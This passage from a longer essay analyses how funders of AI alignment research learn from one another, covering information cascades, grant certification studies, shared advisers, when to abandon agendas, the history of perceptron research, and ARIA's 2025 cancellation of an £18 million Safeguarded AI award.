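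It can be sensible for a funder to copy other funders. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper he is reviewing. He can't judge its quality perfectly, so the news should make him more inclined to reject it. A third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason to do so. An information cascade begins when someone would make the same choice whatever their own evidence showed, because of what others have already done.

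We can apply their model to funders. Suppose funders decide one at a time whether to back an agenda that initially has even odds of being productive. Each funder has a private review that is right 75% of the time, and can see earlier funders' decisions but not their reviews.

1. The first funder follows its review.
2. The second can work out what the first review was. If the first funder made a grant and the second has a favourable review, it makes a grant too. If its review is unfavourable, the two reviews cancel out and it tosses a coin.
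3. If the first two both made grants, the third does the same even if its own review is unfavourable. The two grants have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.2:1, and an unfavourable review reduces that only to 1.4:1.
4. The fourth funder knows that the third would have made a grant anyway, so it learns nothing from the third grant. It is in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, as does everyone after it.

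If the first two funders disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. But a cascade almost always begins within a few decisions, and with these numbers it leads to the wrong decision about 19% of the time. A single funder would be wrong 25% of the time, so a long sequence of funders is only slightly more reliable. If 11 funders instead shared their reviews and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

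The mistake is even larger for an outsider who counts grants. If ten funders in a row back the agenda and she treats each grant as an independent review worth 3:1, she will get odds of 59,049:1, when the correct odds are still 4.2:1.

Because a cascade rests on so few reviews, a small amount of public evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the chance of ending up in the correct cascade over 1,000 decisions if someone occasionally publishes a report as accurate as one private review. The chance rises from 81% with no reports to 86% with an average of one and 98% with an average of ten. Alignment researchers publish far more results per funder than that, so a wrong cascade would probably not last as long as in the basic model.

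The model also allows only a yes or a no, whereas funders choose an amount. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. Other donors could learn more from Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to give MIRI $500,000, when it had considered $1.5 million a year, than they could have from a yes alone.

How much later funders can learn also depends on who decides first. If the first funder's reviews are slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second should copy its decision immediately, and later funders will have only one review to go on. Later funders will learn more if the first funder's reviews are slightly less accurate, because the second will then rely on its own. Coefficient Giving is the largest foundation in alignment, so smaller donors may reasonably assume that it has reviewed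 proposals more carefully than they could. If they all act on that assumption, the field could have less information than it would if the leading funder's reviews were less accurate.

### Does a grant certify the winner or pay for its work?

An award might help an organisation by certifying it, which means persuading others that an expert judge has found it promising, or simply by providing money. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, tried to separate these explanations with data on small-business grants from the US Department of Energy. The initial awards paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work testing whether a technology was feasible.

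*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study, explains the design in detail. In each competition, officials ranked about ten applicants on average, partly using written reviews by outside experts. A separate office decided how many would win, usually one or two, and the officials didn't know the number when they ranked the applicants. Howell could therefore compare the lowest-ranked winner with the highest-ranked loser, much as Azoulay and colleagues used medical grants near the cut-off. An award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

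Investors could see which firms had won but not how officials had ranked them. Howell found that once she accounted for whether a firm had won, its rank didn't help predict whether it would attract venture capital. If the officials had been good at spotting promising firms, higher-ranked winners should have done better than lower-ranked winners, and narrow losers better than firms at the bottom of the list. A rational investor who knew Howell's result would have given an award a likelihood ratio of about 1:1.

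Nearly all of the 30 investors Howell interviewed said the awards had little value as a signal, although a few saw a small positive signal. Winners could also apply for a further $1 million through another round of selection. If investors had treated an award as a sign of quality, we would expect the larger award to have attracted them too, but Howell found that it had no clear effect on venture capital.

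She concluded that the smaller grants helped because firms used them to show investors that their technology worked. One winner, Oscilla Power, was developing a way to generate electricity from ocean waves. It received a grant in May 2011 for engineering, modelling and prototype testing, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the testing had helped but the grant had no value as certification. Winners in general also filed almost three times as many patents as losers within three years, though some versions of the analysis gave a smaller estimate.

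This is fairly strong evidence against certification, but it depends on investors being rational. They might have been impressed by awards even though the rankings were uninformative, and Howell accepted that she couldn't rule certification out. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) also acknowledges that she couldn't observe how firms spent the money. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024) studied a European programme modelled on the American one, and the slides for their study, *The causal effects of R&D grants*, also report that grants worked mainly through funding.

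The winners in Howell's study were almost twice as likely to attract venture capital, even though the officials seem to have had no skill at picking them. Judging the officials by the winners' success would have credited them with the effect of the money. Similarly, if an alignment funder's grantees publish better work than the applicants it rejected, that isn't good evidence that the funder chose well. A better test would be whether the grantees it ranked highest outperformed those that only just got funded.

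Alignment reviewers may well do better on such a test than the energy officials did, because they judge research in their own field, whereas the officials' rankings had to predict which firms would appeal to investors. But until a funder publishes results from one, a researcher should be cautious about assigning its grants a high likelihood ratio.

### Shared advisers in alignment

Few people have the expertise to judge alignment research, so one person's opinion can easily influence several funders. Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If both funders backed the same theoretical agenda, a researcher would want to know whether he had recommended it to both. People also move between funders and grantees. Several members of the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project now work at Resolution, which Coefficient Giving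 funds. If Resolution takes up an agenda they previously chose to support with government money, its decision partly repeats their earlier judgment.

Part of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was originally going to come from its partnership with Ben Delo, so an outsider who counted Delo as another supporter would probably have been counting Open Philanthropy's judgment twice. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, which gave other donors a reason to give even if they had learned nothing new about its research. Open Philanthropy evidently expected people to draw conclusions from its grants, since it had worried about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly.

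Open Philanthropy also deferred to others' judgment. It gave weight to the 2017 review partly because at least one of its close advisers rated the reviewer as outstanding. The grant therefore depended partly on an adviser's opinion of the reviewer.

This kind of deference can improve decisions. Suppose three funders each employ a generalist who judges agendas correctly 60% of the time, and they could all consult one specialist who is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of the three generalists, judging independently, would be right only 65% of the time, and it would take about 17 generalists to match the specialist. Open Philanthropy's difficulty in finding anyone clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work suggests that good specialists are worth sharing.

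The disadvantage is that all three funders will make the same mistakes. If they rely on the specialist, a productive agenda has a 20% chance of getting no money from any of them. If each follows its own generalist, the chance is 6%. But an unproductive agenda has a 78% chance of getting at least one grant with the generalists, compared with 20% with the specialist. Sharing an adviser is therefore better when the main danger is wasting money on bad agendas, and worse when the main danger is missing a good one. Outsiders should count the specialist's opinion once, however many grants it leads to.

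### What published reasons reveal

Funders can make double counting less likely by explaining their grants. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it wouldn't generally give a laboratory a comparable grant on the strength of such a review alone. It had added the review to an existing case for MIRI, which included its thoughtfulness about AI risk, distinctive perspective and history in the field. Most alignment researchers already knew these things, so they could update only on the review. Anyone who had also read the logical induction paper and formed a view of it should have updated less.

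Published reasons also reveal unfavourable opinions that a grant would otherwise hide. In a cascade, a funder that ignores its own unfavourable review makes the same grant as everyone else, so nobody else learns of the review. Bikhchandani and colleagues' model implies that if funders published their reviews, a long enough run of unfavourable ones would eventually change later decisions. But they also point out that people may find actions more credible than words, and a funder could publish tidier reasons than the ones it acted on.

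A funder's stated reasons can also help researchers interpret its calls for proposals. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for new ways of finding features in neural networks, with a focus on "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", which it described as the most widely studied approach. Someone who saw only the resulting grants might conclude that it no longer considered sparse autoencoders promising, when it may have thought that enough people were already working on them. It also said it could spend substantially more than the planned $40 million if it received enough good applications. A rejection was therefore stronger evidence about a proposal's quality, or at least its fit with the call, than a rejection from a funder that had run out of money.

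Even when a funder gives detailed reasons, it may leave out facts that outsiders need. Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher who reviewed logical induction, so if another donor had cited an outstanding machine learning researcher, outsiders couldn't have told whether it was the same person. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was worth about three times as much per year as its 2017 grant, but it gave other researchers less reason to change their minds about MIRI's work because Open Philanthropy explained it much less fully.

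## How does funding decide which evidence appears next?

Other researchers can learn something about a funder's beliefs from a grant, but they usually learn more later, when the funded work succeeds or fails. If nobody funds the work, that evidence never appears. The earlier model in which money and researchers attracted each other left this out because it fixed the strength of the evidence from the start.

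An agenda that loses its funding stops producing results, and observers can easily mistake the lack of results for failure. How much it should lower their confidence in the agenda depends on how much work was being done. Suppose a well-funded agenda goes seven years without a breakthrough. If 20% of promising agendas and 90% of unpromising ones would go that long without one, someone who started with even odds should now give it an 18% chance of being promising. But if only one or two people were working on it, perhaps 90% of promising agendas and 99% of unpromising ones would have had no breakthrough, and the estimate should fall only to 48%.

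### How a funder can abandon the better agenda

Suppose a funder pays for one project at a time. It knows that an established agenda succeeds in half of its projects. It doesn't know that a new agenda would succeed in 60%, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It funds the new agenda until its estimate of that agenda's success rate falls below 50%, then goes back to the established one for good.

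With a uniform prior, the funder's estimate is (successes + 1) / (projects + 2). After two successes and three failures, it is 3/7, or 43%. The estimate is below 50% whenever failures outnumber successes, so the funder stops as soon as the new agenda has one more failure than it has successes. This happens after the first project 40% of the time.

We can call the chance that it ever happens x. If the first project fails, the new agenda is finished. If it succeeds, the agenda is one success ahead, and the funder will abandon it only if it loses that lead and then falls one behind. Each of those is a fall of one step and has a chance of x, so:

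x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. We can rule out 1, because an agenda that succeeds more often than it fails will sometimes build up a lead and never lose it. The funder therefore abandons the better agenda two thirds of the time, which is the chance of failure divided by the chance of success (0.4/0.6).

A more hopeful funder might start with a Beta(4,1) prior, which gives an initial estimate of 80%. The first funder would hold the same belief after three successes in a row. Failures have to outnumber successes by four before the hopeful funder's estimate falls below 50%. The agenda has to fall one step four times, with a two-thirds chance each time, so the hopeful funder abandons it with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%.

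Even the less hopeful funder always follows its evidence. After one failed project, its best estimate of the new agenda's success rate is one in three, which is lower than the established agenda's rate, so it abandons the new one. It will never find a mistake in its records, because every agenda it abandons has more failures than successes and no later projects to correct the impression.

The funder's mistake is to ignore the value of learning more. After one failure, it still estimates a 25% chance that the new agenda is better than the established one. If it paid for ten more projects on the new agenda before deciding, it would expect about 1.7 fewer successes than from ten projects on the established agenda. But it would sometimes discover that the new agenda was better, and on average this would raise the success rate of all later projects by 3.2 percentage points. The trial is therefore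 worthwhile if the funder expects to pay for more than 52 projects afterwards.

A funder with less money can run a shorter trial. Suppose it can pay for only 20 more projects after the first failure. It tries the new agenda once more, with an expected loss of a sixth of a success, and drops it if that project fails. If the project succeeds, the funder's estimate rises to 50%, so another try has no expected loss. If both projects succeed, which has a one-in-six chance, the estimate rises to 60%, and the funder would expect 1.8 extra successes from spending its last 18 projects on the new agenda. A one-in-six chance of 1.8 extra successes is worth 0.3 of a success, which is more than the trial's expected loss. With only one or two projects left, though, the funder should return to the established agenda.

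### Can researchers share results too quickly?

In the model of funders who copy each other, each funder has a private review whatever it decides to fund, and publishing these reviews leads to better decisions. But sharing can be harmful if only the people working on an agenda get evidence about it.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives the example of four medical researchers who are considering a new treatment. Their estimates of the chance that it is better than the old one are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly disappointing results, which had a 16% chance of happening. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher lowers her estimate to 46%. All four then use the old treatment, and since working with it reveals nothing about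 the new one, they never find out that they were wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance of being better and tried it again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In some groups, researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw everyone's results. The rings settled on the better option more often but took much longer, because good results also spread slowly. When only one person in a group of six was still trying the new option, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody trying it in the next round.

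This effect depends heavily on the options' success rates and the size of the group. Zollman had compared an option that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of the simulations with other values. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points if the better option worked 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. Restricting communication also helped larger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20.

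The funder in the earlier example often makes the wrong choice even though the new agenda is ten percentage points better, because it may give up after a single project. Rosenstock and colleagues also found that the ring had a larger advantage when researchers collected less data in each round. Alignment agendas may resemble these difficult cases, since some have only a few research groups and each project can take months. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these simplified models represent, so the models are a poor reason for alignment researchers to withhold their results.

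Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest better ways to keep a group from giving up too soon, such as having some researchers who are stubborn or like to explore, and requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone rejects a theory. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that strong initial beliefs can preserve a range of approaches, much as limited communication does. The hopeful funder's prior has a similar effect. But when Zollman combined strong beliefs with limited communication, the group never agreed on anything.

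### What happened to neural networks after *Perceptrons*?

Neural networks are a famous example of an agenda that lost support and later recovered. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images by adjusting the strengths of a single layer of connections. The US Office of Naval Research funded it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the machine's limits. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the dispute from papers of the time and interviews with many of the participants.

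Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons that combine the outputs of many small detectors, each of which looks at only part of an image. They proved that such a machine can't tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one detector looks at the whole image. Telling whether the lit points form a single connected shape poses a similar problem. These limits applied to machines with one layer of adjustable connections. Researchers had known since at least 1961 that networks with more layers could do much more, but they lacked a good general method of training them. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about finding one, but this was an intuition they hadn't proved.

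Neural network research was in trouble before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried many times to train networks with several adjustable layers, and Widrow told Olazaran that they "never succeeded". By the mid-1960s the group was moving to adaptive filters, where its learning method worked so well that engineers later used it in modems. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen recalled that money was running out and progress was getting harder. His group hired one of Minsky's students and turned to robotics. Rosen and his colleagues needed up to two years to persuade the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, to fund a robot that used symbolic methods. Some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

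Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had been motivated in their work on *Perceptrons* partly by the funding and energy they thought others were wasting on neural networks. American AI had few funders, so a field that lost favour with the main ones had few alternatives. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI's growth depended largely on public money, and ARPA was the main source of federal support.

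Networks with several adjustable layers remained largely untested. In 1970 Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote in reply to Minsky and Papert that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Rosenblatt died the following year, and only a few scattered researchers continued the work during the 1970s. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. This was weak evidence because so few people were working on the main alternative. The field revived in the 1980s, when researchers showed that they could train networks with several layers using back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error.

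It is less clear that more money would have revived neural network research sooner. Olazaran rightly argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's proofs required people to reject neural networks as a whole. But he also treats one side's technical superiority as a result of winning the argument, and so not as a reason it won. This is hard to reconcile with his interview with Widrow, who had good reason to want his networks to work and gave up largely because he couldn't train them. Minsky gave another explanation for the quiet decade, saying that his book with Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

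The cost of computers may have been another obstacle. One commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hardware for useful neural networks would have been unaffordable at the time, though others there disagree. The failures of the 1960s were a good reason to doubt that anyone would soon train larger networks, but the lack of results in the 1970s added little to that doubt because hardly anyone was trying.

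### Should funders keep paying for agendas they doubt?

Funders have limited money, and they are probably right to abandon most of the agendas they drop. Suppose a funder with a uniform prior tries 100 new agendas, of which 20 would succeed in 60% of their projects and 80 would succeed in 40%. It will eventually abandon all 80 of the worse agendas and about 13 of the better ones. The funder is therefore right about 86% of the time when it abandons an agenda, but it loses about two thirds of the better ones.

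More patience would save some good agendas, but it would be expensive. With the hopeful prior, the funder would lose only about four of the 20 good agendas, but it would pay for an average of 20 projects in each bad agenda before giving up, instead of five. That is 1,200 extra projects across the 80 bad agendas, which would produce 120 fewer successes than the established agenda would have with the same money. To make up for this, the nine or so good agendas saved would each have to run for roughly 130 projects. Some people defended *Perceptrons* for a similar reason. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) makes the more general point that whatever keeps scientists working on different approaches can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

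A funder can also wait by giving the new agenda a small continuing grant. Suppose the funder returns to the established agenda when the new one falls behind, but still gives the new one every tenth project. If the new agenda's true success rate is 60%, its successes will catch up with its failures after an average of five more of its own projects, or about 50 projects in total. It may fall behind again, but it will eventually stay ahead. If its true rate is 40%, the funder will lose about one success in every 100 projects, plus a little more if a lucky run temporarily restores the new agenda's full funding. The small grant doesn't answer Feyerabend's question of how long to wait, but it greatly reduces the number of successes lost by waiting.

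A grant has to be large enough to produce evidence. Two people may be able to keep a theoretical agenda going, but they can't learn much about a method that works only on the largest AI models without access to one. Their lack of results would be almost no evidence about the method. The researchers most willing to stay with a method may also be the least willing to report that it has failed, so the funder should ask them to agree in advance on what would count as a success.

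Universities sometimes provide this kind of support without planning to. Stephen Grossberg was one of the few people who worked on neural networks through the 1970s. He was a professor at MIT until 1975, despite what he later described as hostility from Minsky and Papert. An alignment researcher at an AI company has less protection, because the manager who ends her agenda can also assign her to another one.

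## Who updated first, and what does the order show?

A funder can respond to a study before it is published. Suppose a laboratory finishes experiments in January in which a deception detector fails, and sends a draft to a foundation's adviser in February. The draft makes her lose confidence in the detector in March, so the foundation ends its grants for it in May. The laboratory publishes the study in September, and researchers elsewhere start leaving the agenda in October. Someone who knows only what happened in May, September and October will probably conclude that the foundation gave up on the detector for some reason other than the study.

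To avoid this mistake, a historian needs to find out when:

1. the result first existed
2. each party learned of it privately
3. it changed each party's beliefs
4. it changed a budget
5. it became public.

In the example, the foundation's dates are January, February, March, May and September. Outsiders can usually learn when the budget changed and when the study came out, but they have to reconstruct the other dates.

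The date of a change in belief is the hardest to find, because people often change their minds gradually and don't write it down. A historian may still be able to place it between two other dates. If the adviser praised the detector in a memo in early March and then, in late April, recommended ending the grants, she changed her mind sometime in those seven weeks. Documents from the time are better evidence than later interviews, since someone who knows that the detector failed may remember doubting it sooner than she did.

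### How the public order gets reversed

A funder that sees confidential drafts can seem to act before the evidence exists. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy's advisers reviewed MIRI's logical induction result while it was still confidential, so Open Philanthropy could have acted on the result before most researchers had heard of it.

Grant cycles can also change the apparent order. If a foundation awards grants once a year and a result comes out at a random time, the foundation will wait an average of six months for its next decision, even if its staff change their minds as soon as they read the paper. A researcher whose contract runs until December might lose confidence in the detector in March but have to keep working on it for another nine months. Two funders who read the same paper on the same day can act months apart because one has an earlier deadline.

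Sometimes two organisations change course because the same person changed their mind. If the foundation's adviser also works at a laboratory that uses the detector, her loss of confidence might lead the laboratory to reassign its engineers within a week and the foundation to end its grants two months later. The foundation would seem to have copied the laboratory, although both had followed her advice. A historian would then learn more from when she changed her mind than from which organisation moved first.

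### Do grants come before papers?

In large fields, analysts can compare thousands of grants and papers instead of reconstructing each decision. *Who Leads Whom* (Shi, Nallapati and colleagues, 2010) compared about 471,000 abstracts of computer science papers with about 17,000 abstracts of grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Nearly all the abstracts dated from 1991 to 2008.

An algorithm identified 150 topics from words that tended to appear in the same abstracts, and estimated how much of each abstract was about each topic. Shi and colleagues averaged these estimates over each year's papers to measure a topic's popularity among researchers, and over each year's grants to measure its popularity at the NSF. This gave two curves for each topic, which they rescaled by subtracting each curve's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They could then compare when the curves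 rose and fell, even if the topic was more common in one collection than in the other.

Finally, they slid the curve for papers backwards and forwards in time until it best matched the curve for grants. If P(y) and G(y) are a topic's rescaled popularity in papers and grants in year y, the score for a shift of τ years is:

C(τ) = the sum, over all years y, of P(y + τ) × G(y)

The score is high if the topic tended to be unusually popular in papers τ years after it was unusually popular in grants. If the score is highest at τ = 3, papers lag grants by three years.

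Papers led in 49 topics, grants led in 67, and the two moved together in 34. Papers were two years ahead in security and cryptography, while grants were three years ahead in neural networks.

This is only weak evidence that grants usually come first. Grants led in 58% of the 116 topics that had a leader, and if a coin toss had decided each topic, we would see a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The lags for individual topics stayed the same when Shi and colleagues changed the number of topics, which suggests that the lags don't depend much on how the algorithm divided up the field. But any two curves have a time shift at which they match best, even if they look nothing alike. For example, kernel machines (a family of machine learning methods) became more popular in papers while becoming less popular in grants. The best shift for those two curves wouldn't tell us whether grants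 or papers led.

Neural networks mostly lost popularity over this period, in both grants and papers, so the NSF's three-year lead could mean that it lost interest first. Shi and colleagues suggested instead that the NSF may have had high confidence in the field.

Even a clear lead wouldn't show that grants caused the papers, because researchers often apply for grants for work they have already started. A computer scientist might have an idea in 2000, get it working in 2001, describe it in an application, win the grant in 2002 and publish a journal article in 2003. The grant would come a year before the article, even though the work in the article persuaded the NSF to award it. Computer scientists also tend to present their work at conferences before they publish it in journals, and the papers in this comparison came from a database of journals, so some of the grants' lead may just be the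 time journals take to publish. The NSF and the researchers may also both have been responding to an earlier result, perhaps from a company.

Researchers who later studied operations research and management science in China found a more consistent order. When they compared which keywords appeared together in grants and in papers, grants were about one to two years ahead. This makes grants useful for spotting where a field is going, which was the study's purpose. But writing up research and getting it through review can also take roughly that long, so we can't tell from the lead whether the grants changed what anyone worked on. The researchers also found that grants closely resembled the previous year's papers, as we would expect if many applicants propose to continue their current work.

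### Granger causality and anticipation

Economists have a more formal way to test whether one thing leads another. Clive Granger, a British economist, proposed in 1969 that we could say X causes Y, in a limited sense, if X's past helps to predict Y better than we could from everything else we know, including Y's own past. This is now known as Granger causality. To test whether budgets Granger-cause staffing, an analyst might estimate:

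A(t) = a × A(t − 1) + b × M(t − 1) + error

Here A(t) is the number of researchers working on an agenda in year t, and M(t) is its budget that year. If b is clearly different from zero, last year's budget helps predict this year's staff beyond what last year's staff already predicts, which means that budgets Granger-cause staffing.

The test does better than simply matching two curves, because it takes into account that an agenda with many researchers this year will probably have many next year. But it can still find a cause where there isn't one. Let E(t) be the strength of the results that appear in year t, and imagine that nobody can predict them. Researchers respond after one year and funders after two:

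A(t) = E(t − 1)

M(t) = E(t − 2)

It follows that M(t) = A(t − 1), so last year's staffing perfectly predicts this year's budget, and past budgets don't help predict it. Staffing therefore Granger-causes budgets, even though the funders paid no attention to the researchers. If the analyst also had data on the results, staffing would add nothing to her prediction. In alignment research she often won't have that data, because laboratories keep many results private.

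The test can also reverse cause and effect when people act on what they expect to happen. Suppose a foundation tells a research group in March that it will receive a grant the following January, and the group starts hiring straight away. Staff numbers rise before the recorded budget does, so staffing appears to cause funding, even though the promise of money caused the hiring. The analyst could fix this by using the date of the promise instead of the date of the payment, if anyone recorded it.

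### Why ARIA cancelled an £18 million award

The order of events is much clearer when a funder describes its own decision, as the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did in 2025. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and aimed to use advanced AI to produce narrower systems, such as software for balancing a power grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety.

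The programme had three parts. The first was a toolkit for describing a system mathematically and checking proofs about it. The second was machine learning research to make advanced AI good at using the toolkit. In the third, teams would apply the results in industry.

ARIA planned to give the machine learning work to a single new organisation. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Then, on 25 June 2025, it opened a call for an £18 million award, with a deadline of 1 October. In the call document, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for 30 to 50 pages on the research and on how the organisation would govern itself. The host had to be a British nonprofit, and applicants had to show that, if they won, other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million. To widen the field that summer,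 ARIA also invited teams that had missed the earlier round to submit shortened proposals until 17 August.

Shortly before the October deadline, ARIA cancelled the call. The director, David Dalrymple, explained why in an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. He was responding to a trend over four or five models, not to any single one. Many of the abilities that the new organisation was supposed to develop now seemed likely to appear soon anyway, so paying a dedicated team to develop them was worth much less.

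Dalrymple had already concluded that he would probably choose none of the applicants, but it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the process so late. When he mentioned his view to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer, the CTO asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

| What happened | When |
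|---|---|
| The results existed | As companies released four or five models over roughly a year |
| The director knew about them | Not stated, though METR published its measurements |
| His belief changed | Before the conversation about cancelling |
| The budget changed | Shortly before 1 October 2025 |
| ARIA explained why | 28 November 2025 |

His change of belief and the change of budget were separate events, and a colleague's question connected them. Without that question, ARIA would have read the proposals and might have announced before the end of the year that it had chosen none of them. Outsiders could easily have taken that as a judgment on the applicants, though the reason would have been the same.

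ARIA had already considered that general AI progress might overtake the project. In June it had asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI and "assuming no slowdown". By the autumn, Dalrymple seems to have changed his estimate of how fast those improvements would come.

ARIA, then, cancelled the award because evidence had changed its assessment. The applicants lost a chance at £18 million whether or not they agreed with Dalrymple. Their expected loss was much smaller than £18 million, since he already thought it more likely than not that nobody would win. If five equally strong teams had applied, each would have had less than a 10% chance of the award, worth under £1.8 million on average. Each would also have lost its commitments from other funders, because those depended on ARIA's award. Someone who saw several funders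 drop the same project might have thought that each had judged it unfavourably, when only ARIA had.

It isn't clear whether ARIA changed its mind before the applicants did, because ARIA's account covers only its own thinking. The applicants could read METR's measurements too, and some may have had similar doubts while writing their proposals.

### What ARIA funded instead

ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and, according to Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, put it towards a larger and faster version of the toolkit. This was a big increase, as ARIA (2025) had originally set aside £14.2 million for the toolkit's software and user interfaces, although the toolkit's theoretical and social research had separate budgets.

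The same evidence counted against one part of the programme and in favour of another. If general-purpose models were going to become good at mathematical proof without its help, ARIA had less reason to pay for specialised ones, but a toolkit that all these models could use would be more valuable. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on problems from the toolkit, which ARIA planned to release for free.

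Early in 2026 ARIA also changed the applications part. It had planned a first phase of £5.4 million and a second of £8.4 million, for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. It let the existing projects finish but dropped the second phase in favour of cybersecurity. The programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason for this change. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than letting people use a general-purpose chatbot. That made more sense while it seemed possible that companies wouldn't release high-risk models openly, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had ruled this out.

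Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams to build important software, such as protection for the networks that control infrastructure, and to prove mathematically that it is secure. Ammann made the case for this in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to the Society for Technological Advancement published in SoTA Letters. Proofs of this kind have always taken a lot of work. It took about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. But on a 2025 benchmark covering three proof languages, off-the-shelf AI models could produce verified code for 27% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the language. Ammann acknowledged that a proof is only as good as the specification it checks the code against, and that getting the specification right for a real system is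 still hard.

The new call also lets ARIA change its plans sooner when its beliefs change. Under the cancelled call, one organisation would have worked towards a series of milestones until the end of 2027. The replacement, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify something for six weeks, a separate team attacks it for a week, and in the last week they review the attacks and choose the next target with ARIA. If AI models improve faster than ARIA expects, it can choose harder targets within two months. ARIA chose eight projects and gave them £22 million.

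### What the order can rule out

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule out some explanations of a shift. ARIA's revised thesis, for example, supports its claim of rapid AI progress with a link to measurements that METR published in January 2026. Those measurements can't have led ARIA to move the £18 million, because it had cancelled the call the previous autumn. The year of progress that Dalrymple described in his November interview also includes about two months after the cancellation, and any models released in those months can't have influenced the decision.

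The dates also rule out bad final proposals as the reason ARIA cancelled the call, since it wasn't due to review them until late October. ARIA could still have had a low opinion of the field in general, because it had already seen earlier proposals from some of the teams. The new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, may have encouraged the later turn to cybersecurity. She had led a well-known American programme on provably secure software, and was about to join ARIA when Dalrymple gave his interview. But her predecessor approved the cancellation.

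It is harder to tell when ARIA adopted a reason it published later. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with mathematical guarantees had become less likely, and that the programme was therefore concentrating on making society more resilient. Dalrymple hadn't given this as a reason for the change in November. ARIA might have lost hope in such an agreement over the winter, or might already have been doubtful when it cancelled the call.

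Dates that don't rule out an explanation may still make it less likely. In the deception detector example, we may be unsure whether researchers left because they read the study or because their funding ended. If they left because of the study, there is perhaps an 80% chance that they would leave before the budget fell. If they left because of the money, the chance might be only 10%, since a few would hear about the cut early. Finding that they left first would then favour the study as the explanation, with a likelihood ratio of 8:1. But if the records give the wrong order 30% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.8:1. Spending an hour finding out when the foundation told its grantees about the cut could be more useful than a sophisticated analysis of the published dates.

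The order in which people updated cannot show that whoever moved first was right. A nervous funder that cancels a programme after every surprising measurement will often act before a careful one that waits for a second measurement. Dalrymple acted before most of the abilities he expected had appeared, so his decision was only as good as his reasons for believing his forecast.

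## How can one tell whether an update was justified?

A good decision can turn out badly. Suppose a careful review leads a foundation to give one agenda a 10% chance of success and its equally expensive rival a 30% chance, so the foundation funds the rival. If another donor keeps the first agenda alive and it succeeds, the foundation will look foolish, although it should make the same choice again on the same evidence. A careless foundation that drops an agenda on a whim will look wise whenever the agenda happens to fail. The outcome therefore says only a little about whether an update was justified. Five questions are more useful:

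1. Did the decision-maker have the evidence at the time?
2. Did the evidence bear on the agenda's promise?
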